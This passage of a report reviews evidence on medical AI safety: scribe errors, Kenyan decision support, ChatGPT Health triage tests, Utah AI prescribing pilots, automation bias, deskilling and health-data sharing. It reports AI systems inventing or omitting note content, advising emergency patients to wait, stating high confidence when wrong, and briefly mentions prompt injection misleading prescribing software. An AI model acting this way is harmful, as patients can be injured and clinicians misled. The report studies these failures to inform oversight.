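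The Dutch-language scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg" (plant care), an error that is easy to catch. It also once inserted advice to continue chemotherapy into a cardiology note, after the patient had described a history of cancer. A tired doctor is more likely to miss the chemotherapy error because it fits the patient's history.

Omissions are even harder to notice, because the clinician has to remember what the draft leaves out. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 items wrong in simulated medication histories, and only 10 of these were omissions. But one wrong entry recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

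Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as someone reviewed every note before filing it. The study measured errors by asking clinicians to audit their own notes. Clinicians who overlooked an error when signing a note may overlook it again in the audit, and people tend to accept a machine's draft even when it is wrong (automation bias).

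If a doctor signs a note without catching an error, the error becomes part of the patient's history. For example, a woman might tell her doctor that she has stopped taking her blood thinner, but the AI scribe leaves this out and the signed note still lists the drug. A hospital pharmacist later copies the list, and another language model summarises both documents for the emergency department. The drug now appears in three places, which looks like confirmation, although all three entries come from one omission. If she then has a stroke, doctors may withhold a clot-dissolving drug because they believe she is still taking the blood thinner.

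Software can pass on the same mistake. Epic's sepsis model, for example, uses diagnoses and medicines from the record as inputs and cannot distinguish real entries from invented ones. Developers who train a new model on these notes also train it on the errors. If the scribe tends to leave out one kind of symptom, the new model will underestimate how often that symptom occurs. None of the scribe studies tracked what happened after an error entered a note, so how often these errors injure someone is unknown.

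### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

The best evidence on advice to clinicians comes from 16 clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who train for three years and diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In 2024 Penda added a button to its record system. Pressing it sent the visit notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Clinical officers used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations over three months.

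In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these encounters. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, the reviewers rated 37 as major concerns and 78 as minor. The most common fault was an unsuitable medicine. Of the 67 harmful recommendations that reached the final record, clinical officers fully adopted 25 and partly adopted 42.

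In 118 encounters, the tool reduced a risk already present in the clinician's first notes. The paper's abstract describes all of these risks as fully mitigated, but its results section reports that 67 were fully mitigated and 51 partly. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

More patients benefited than were harmed, but clinical officers followed 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the helpful advice. Part of this gap may exist because the harmful advice was often easier to follow. An audit of the major concerns found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinical officer had already written down. Following that advice only means leaving the plan alone, whereas following good advice usually means changing it. The study also had no comparison group, and the ratings were partly subjective, with one reviewer accounting for 10 of the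 37 major concerns.

A randomised trial then tested a second version, which ran automatically and marked each case green, yellow or red. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

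After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Before adjustment, failure was more common with the tool, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread between clinics. One clinic accounted for 23% of the patients treated with the tool and under 9% of the others.

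The two Kenyan results can both be true, because the safety review counted bad advice in notes and the trial counted patients who did not get better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if their treatment is imperfect, and about 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure. At the review's rates, about 214 of the 4,693 patients in the trial's tool group would have had harmful advice in their notes, and the tool would have reduced an existing risk for about 377. If one in 50 of these effects determined whether treatment failed, the tool would have caused about four failures and prevented about eight. A trial with roughly 100 failures in each group cannot detect a net difference of four.

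The two studies also tested different versions of the tool, and the second had instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. Physicians who reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so frequent harm is unlikely, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. The researchers planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, and in later simulations, detecting modest differences in rare events required more than 100,000 patients. The tool made clinical officers more likely to record a suitable diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71), but this did not lead to a measurable gain in patients' health within two weeks.

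### Assistants for patients, tested alone

Unlike Penda's tool, a consumer assistant has no trained person between the model and the patient. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, which stores readings from watches and phones. They can then ask about a blood test or a fast heart rate and get an answer that draws on their own data. The most dangerous mistake is to tell someone with an emergency that care can wait.

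Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. It had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

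That headline figure rests on two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The researchers also ran a separate test with four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Responses | Told to wait 24 to 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Across all six illnesses, the rate is 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is an estimate of how often real users with emergencies get bad advice, because that depends on which emergencies they have. The assistant seems weakest on illnesses that are getting worse but are not yet dramatic. In the asthma cases, its explanation mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, a sign of failing breathing, but noted that he could still speak in full sentences and advised him to wait.

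Giving the model more data may not fix this. When the researchers added laboratory results and vital signs, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9% across all cases with a single correct answer. But the share of emergency cases in which the model advised waiting went from 47% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. In one case, a 27-year-old said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results.

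The test may have made the assistant look worse by requiring it to answer with a single letter and not letting it ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared five models under these rules and with messages written the way patients write, and argues that the format accounts for part of the failure rate. A model that could ask whether the inhaler was still helping might well give better advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue instead that their test was easy, because its cases were complete and real people leave symptoms out.

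Other 2026 tests also found missed emergencies, though fewer. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, the advice was not urgent enough in 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 responses that underrated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23, and in 95.6% of all 1,665 ratings, so a user can learn almost nothing from a chatbot's confidence about whether its answer is right.

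The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that studies of these tools in actual primary care report missed-case rates between 2% and 17.2%, though they define a missed case in different ways. None of the studies attributed a serious injury to the software, but their small size makes rare harm hard to detect.

### Assistants for patients, with people using them

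Testing a model alone shows how it handles a well-written description, which a frightened person at home may not provide. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested models both alone and with people using them. The study asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios and say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. It randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search.

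Given the whole scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

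Information got lost at two points in the conversations. First, the models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of chats, far less often than when the models had the full scenario. Of the 30 chats the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. Second, many participants did not pick the right condition from the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per chat, about a third of them correct, and people had little basis for choosing between them.

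Small differences in wording could also affect the advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for what the user has left out. But only a trial with real users can show whether a newer assistant helps them. In this study, scores on medical questions barely predicted how people did with the models, and tests with simulated patients, played by another language model, did not predict it well either. Tested alone, Llama 3 scored highest (99.2%) and Command R+ lowest (90.8%), but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in the most chats with real people, although the margins of error overlap.

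### Prescription renewals in Utah

Like a consumer assistant, a program that prescribes depends on what the patient tells it, but it also acts on that information. US states normally allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah can suspend such rules for a company that agrees to a supervised trial, and that by October 2026 the state had four AI pilots in medicine, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

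Doctronic's was the first, in January 2026. It renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days and covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions, but no controlled substances. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the steps. A patient proves their identity on a website. A chatbot then asks about their medicines and medical history and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic.

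Supervision loosens in three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes out. In the second, physicians review renewals soon afterwards, and in the third they check a random sample. For the second phase, the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems describes a review of every decision for 1,000 patients, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

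In May, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Where they wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

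These figures are encouraging but have some weaknesses. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The 97% is also a lenient measure, because one approval out of two counts as success. The physicians judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered, so they would not know about a new side effect if the patient never mentioned it.

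A state memorandum of 6 May examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists better use of such records among the improvements to the pilot. The slides also report that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another, that most disagreements carried mild risk, and that the state had removed one drug from the list.

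### Critics and replies

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after it was in place. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor adjusts the dose and looks for side effects and new drug interactions. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that the software has to make these checks itself, that physicians were still approving every renewal, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. The physicians' approval answers the objection only for the first phase, since the pilot is meant to end the need for physicians to approve every renewal. The state has since set up a working group with the board.

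TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises two other objections from Michelle Mello, a Stanford law and health policy professor. The contract is unclear about who pays if an error injures a patient, and companies may change a tool substantially after it passes its first review.

The state has acted on liability. The slides list clearer terms for Doctronic, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, bars the company from limiting its legal liability for harm from the software's output. The concern about later changes to the software is harder to address. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. In its May data sheet, the state had called overcaution appropriate for a new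 system and said it was not rushing to reduce it. If Doctronic does loosen the system, the agreement rates from the first phase will describe an earlier version of the software.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for a medical licence. Doctronic considers its service part of medical practice, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

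### What 100 clean cases can show

Nolla Health's pilot, which Utah announced in October 2026, goes further by issuing first prescriptions for acne, so its software has to diagnose the patient as well as judge whether a drug is suitable. The state limits it to a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which keeps the harm from most errors small. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

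If the physician finds no error in the first 100, the true error rate could still be well above zero. The highest rate p that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one at which 100 clean cases in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>100</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.03

At an error rate of 3%, 300 of every 10,000 prescriptions would be wrong. Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, has to pass a longer test. A physician must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and then more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Because those thresholds allow some disagreements, the test can't rule out error rates as low as it could if it allowed none.

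| Cases reviewed | Errors found | Highest true error rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 0 | 3.0% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0 | 0.6% |
| 250 (Legion, first stage) | 0 | 1.2% |
| 250 (Legion, most that the threshold allows) | 4 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 (Legion, most that the threshold allows) | 9 | 1.6% |

For mild side effects from a skin cream, a limit of 3% may be tolerable. To show that an error happens less than once in 1,000 prescriptions, a physician would need to review about 3,000 cases without finding one. The calculation assumes that the first patients resemble later ones, that the software does not change, and that the physician recognises every error. A patient who answers a question wrongly, or who words a message to trick the model (prompt injection), could mislead both the software and the physician checking it.

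After the 500th patient, how soon anyone notices a problem depends on how many prescriptions physicians check each week. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the physician would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one error in a given week and would find the first after five weeks on average. With 100 checks a week, the chance would be 63%. Utah has not yet published results from Nolla's pilot.

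## Supervision by clinicians and patients

The usual safeguard against a bad score, note or prescription is a person who checks it and can overrule it. The FDA, the European Union and WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ (2026). Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes it from a human on the loop, where the software acts first and staff review its actions afterwards. Utah's prescribing pilots start with a human in the loop and move towards a human on the loop.

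Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) argue that a clinician's involvement alone is not enough. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists the four conditions they consider necessary.

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Clinicians who saw sepsis alerts one patient at a time could not tell that version 1 of Epic's model missed two-thirds of cases |
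| Time to assess the output | A nurse has two minutes for an alert that would take ten to check |
| Authority to challenge it | A radiologist orders a scan they think pointless because the software marked something and they fear a lawsuit |
| A practical way to intervene | A woman notices that her pump has given too much insulin, but nobody can take it out again |

Hospitals can make someone responsible for an AI system without giving them the time, knowledge, authority and technical means to supervise it. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted discharge summary for a newborn may be held responsible for details that only the night nurse or the parents saw. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* examines this mismatch. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to give supervisors of high-risk systems the authority and technical means to switch those systems off, according to *The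 EU AI Act*, a compliance guide. The law cannot give supervisors the time or knowledge they also need.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Researchers can test supervisors by planting wrong advice and counting how often they accept it. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), 457 clinicians judged written cases of hospitalised patients. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the advice came from a systematically biased AI model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that image-based explanations gave the clinicians no significant protection. Sánchez (2026) suggests in *Augmentation or erosion?* that explanations may fail because most are approximations computed after the prediction. A persuasive explanation can therefore raise a clinician's trust without helping the clinician tell correct advice from incorrect.

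Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

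At those rates, if software were wrong on 50 of every 1,000 mammograms, very experienced readers would miss about 27 of the errors and inexperienced readers about 40. In practice, radiologists could do better or worse. The radiologists in the study had no patient at stake, which may have made them less careful, but 12 errors in 40 also gave them more reason to doubt the software than a good commercial product would.

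*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested a real product. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each read the scans once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless. The three least experienced readers rated these spots certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the software and 9 without it. The three most experienced readers rated the spots certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings both times.

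The software also helped the inexperienced readers, whose sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose half of the scans because they contained aneurysms that the software had found. Two radiologists told the researchers that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it.

A missing alert can also mislead clinicians. Ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. According to Sánchez, their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The readers seem to have taken an unmarked image as reassurance. The test was small and contained far more AI errors than a normal day's work.

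Training does not remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

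*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where neither group's advice contained errors, the difference on the other three was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that around 30% of the participants never consulted ChatGPT. Every participant had taken the AI training course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

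Wrong advice from AI systems may mislead clinicians no more than wrong advice from colleagues. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Tasks on which clinician and machine do better together

A tool that misleads a few clinicians can still improve care overall. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

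Software that marks suspicious tissue on colonoscopy video has also helped doctors find more adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In a trial with 685 patients, the share in whom doctors found at least one adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain in ordinary practice is smaller. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, gave the software to randomly selected Veterans Health Administration facilities. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at those facilities and fell slightly at the others, across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

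Results are weaker when the doctor has to work out a diagnosis from scratch. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that results are weaker for diagnosis because the output is harder to check. A doctor can recheck a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The Goh trial did not test this explanation.

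*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in the journal BMJ Digital Health & AI, points to this pattern, in which AI alone outperforms physicians who have the same AI. The pattern is not a strong argument against supervision, because the written cases differ from real consultations, where someone first has to find out what is wrong with the patient. Language models that did well on complete descriptions did much worse when members of the public supplied the facts.

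*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial that more closely resembled a real visit. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, randomly assigned to have an AI assistant display possible diagnoses as they talked or to work without it. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Doctors working without the assistant could not look anything up, which tilted the comparison in its favour. One of the authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

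The assistant also ran unseen in the consultations without help, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached its wrong diagnosis on their own. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it. The difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). In another study, Kenyan clinical officers followed 58% of harmful advice, but there was no hidden-advice group, so it is unclear how often they would have made the same mistakes anyway.

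### Alert fatigue

Supervisors may judge alerts less well after seeing many of them, a problem called alert fatigue. It is a particular danger with sepsis scores, because most of their alarms are false. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) looked for alert fatigue in 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital, grouped by their place in the doctor's day.

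| Share of colonoscopies with an adenoma found | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First to third procedure of the day | 49.9% | 39.4% |
| Fourth to seventh procedure | 39.9% | 40.9% |

The AI's benefit disappeared after the third procedure. The most likely reason is that doctors paid less attention to the alerts. Ordinary tiredness does not explain the loss, because detection without AI held steady all day. However, the researchers did not measure responses to individual alerts, and patients with later appointments may have differed from the earlier ones.

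False alarms probably make clinicians' supervision worse. *The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy* describes a comparison of two systems in over 3,000 patients. The system with a false-positive rate of 0.6% raised adenoma detection to 50.4%, from 44.3% in standard colonoscopy. The other system had a false-positive rate of 3.2%, and detection with it was 43.4%, no better than in standard colonoscopy.

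Some doctors respond by switching the software off. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists, doctors who perform colonoscopies. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert. Most late-career endoscopists had stopped using the system, although some tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved. The sample is too small to establish how common either habit is.

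### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on software every day may become worse at working without it, and their judgement is then no longer an independent check on the software. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced detection software. Because the centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, the researchers could compare unassisted procedures from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after (American College of Gastroenterology, 2025). Adenoma detection in these procedures fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

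Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. Inexperienced endoscopists did so in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after, but the gain from before to after almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which endoscopist performed each procedure (odds ratio 1.03).

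The two results conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds ratio for finding such a polyp after the software was removed, compared with before it was introduced, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so a moderate loss of skill would fit both. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are among those the software helps most to find and among which a loss of vigilance might show first. The Polish study, however, compared only two short periods, and its patients may have changed between them. Neither study shows how a decade of daily use would affect clinicians' skill.

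### Patients as supervisors

Trained staff on duty supervise AI in a hospital, but at home the supervisor is often the patient, who is also the one at risk. Definitions of human oversight tend to overlook the patient's role. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, for instance, counts only health system staff as the human in the loop.

Automated insulin delivery can be difficult for the wearer to supervise. The wearer's only information may be a plausible glucose reading from a faulty sensor, or the wearer may be asleep or too confused by low glucose to respond to an alarm.

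A seven-year-old's insulin pump can go unattended even when both the child and a parent are supposed to supervise it. The pump might raise a false blockage alarm at 1 a.m. and stop delivering insulin until someone restarts it. If the child sleeps through the alarm, the parent in the next room has silenced their phone, and nobody notices until 7 a.m., the child goes six hours without insulin.

Manufacturers can make devices less dependent on the wearer. For example, an insulin pump that pauses delivery when it forecasts low glucose doesn't need anyone to be awake for that step. When a failure does require a person, the alarm can go to a second phone and grow louder until someone answers, although a wearer who lives alone may have nobody else to alert.

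Patients who consult a chatbot have time and full authority to refuse its advice, but they seldom have the medical knowledge to judge it. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) warn in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* that patients who state a preference for one diagnosis may steer the model's reasoning towards what they already believe. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* proposes that patients should be able to decline AI, question its recommendation and reach a human reviewer, but concedes that a right to refuse means little where no reasonable alternative exists.

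### Remedies for over-reliance

Software can withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2023 study in which selectively hiding recommendations reduced automation bias. Withholding advice also carries a risk, as shown by the screening readers who missed cancers on unmarked images. If a blank screen can mean either "nothing found" or "no opinion", the reader may take it as an all-clear, so the software has to state when it is withholding advice.

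Researchers are still testing whether it helps to show physicians how uncertain a model is. A randomised trial in Lahore gives physicians six ChatGPT recommendations, three with serious errors. One group also sees the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* listed the trial as recruiting 50 participants. A confidence signal helps only if it drops when the model is wrong, and the chatbots that underrated psychiatric emergencies reported high confidence every time.

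Clinicians can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This leaves evidence of what they thought unaided and avoids the order used by Kim and colleagues, whose radiologists looked at the software's marks first. But clinicians can still defer to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was that they trusted the AI over their first judgement. According to Sánchez, nobody has evaluated how forming a diagnosis before consulting the system affects diagnostic performance.

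Indirect evidence supports limiting workload. The colonoscopy results suggest that fewer false alarms help. A hospital could also turn off the software or switch doctors after the third procedure, though Huang and colleagues did not test such a limit. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that filtering alerts before they reach physicians can simply move the work to someone else.

Sánchez also proposes two ways to monitor supervision, both untested. Hospitals could track how often clinicians override the software, although a rate near zero may mean blind acceptance or an accurate model. They could also audit clinicians' work without AI at regular intervals. For an individual doctor this would be very slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, the number of procedures needed in each period is:

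n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ (0.284 − 0.224)² ≈ 820

The Polish endoscopists averaged about 38 unassisted procedures each in three months. At that pace, one doctor would need more than five years to complete each side of the comparison. A hospital could detect a general decline sooner by pooling its endoscopists' results, but the pooled figure would not identify which doctors had declined.

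## What collected health data reveals and who receives it

Clinicians and patients can see the advice that an AI system gives them, but they rarely see where the data behind it goes. Hospitals pass records to researchers, app developers pass users' answers to advertising companies, and a buyer can acquire a failed company's whole database. Any of these recipients may also infer things that the patient never told anyone.

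### Who receives the data

| Source | Who else receives it | Purpose | What the company or study promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records of UK Biobank volunteers | Approved researchers around the world | Health research | Researchers would not get names or contact details |
| Flo, a period-tracking app (2016–2019) | Meta and Google | Advertising and app statistics | Flo would keep the information confidential |
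| BetterHelp, an online therapy service (until 2020) | Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising firm Criteo | Advertising | BetterHelp would use health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling |
| Fitbit watches | Google, which owns Fitbit | Fitness features and research | Google would not use the health data for its ads |
| ChatGPT Health | OpenAI, and b.well, which connects users' medical records | Answering health questions | OpenAI would not train its main models on health conversations |

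Some of these promises are firmer than others. Google made its promise binding in Europe for ten years to win approval in 2020 for buying Fitbit. A court can override a company's promise about storage, as happened in May 2025, when a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order lasted until September. ChatGPT Health did not exist yet, but many people had already asked ChatGPT about their symptoms.

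Hospital records can also reach people inside the health service who have no reason to read them. NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 patient data breaches since 2021 and referred 409 of them (14%) to the data protection regulator, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026). Some of the breaches they did not refer may have been minor. Trusts also monitor access in different ways, and one that seldom checks will find few breaches.

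### How Flo users' answers reached Meta

The best-documented case of an app passing on health data is Flo's, because it went to trial. The *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how the data was passed on, based mainly on testimony from Serge Egelman, a computer scientist who tested old versions of the app and captured its network traffic.

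1. A new user had to complete a survey. It covered her goal (for example, getting pregnant), her last period, the length of her periods and cycle, and her year of birth.
2. When she tapped "Next", Flo's code recorded the name of the question and a value for her answer.
3. Flo's code then triggered Facebook's software development kit (SDK), a ready-made component that developers build into their own apps.
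4. The SDK sent the question and the value to Meta's servers, along with identifiers for her phone that Meta could match to a Facebook profile.
5. After the survey, the app calculated where she was in her cycle or that she was pregnant, and the SDK sent that too.

For the questions about her last period and the length of her cycle, Meta received only "known" or "unknown". But the fifth step gave Meta much of the missing information by sending the day of her cycle and whether her fertile days had passed.

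In August 2025 a jury found that Meta had broken a California law against recording confidential communications without consent, and the judge upheld the verdict the next month. A Meta spokesperson called the claims false and pointed out that the company's terms forbid developers to send health data, according to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*. Meta received the data anyway, and the court found that the company wanted it for advertising.

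The law sets damages at $5,000 per violation. Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025) reported that the users' lawyers estimated 1.6 million people could claim. At one violation each, damages would total $8 billion. Dinzeo and Swift (2026) gave a lower figure in August 2026 in *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion*.

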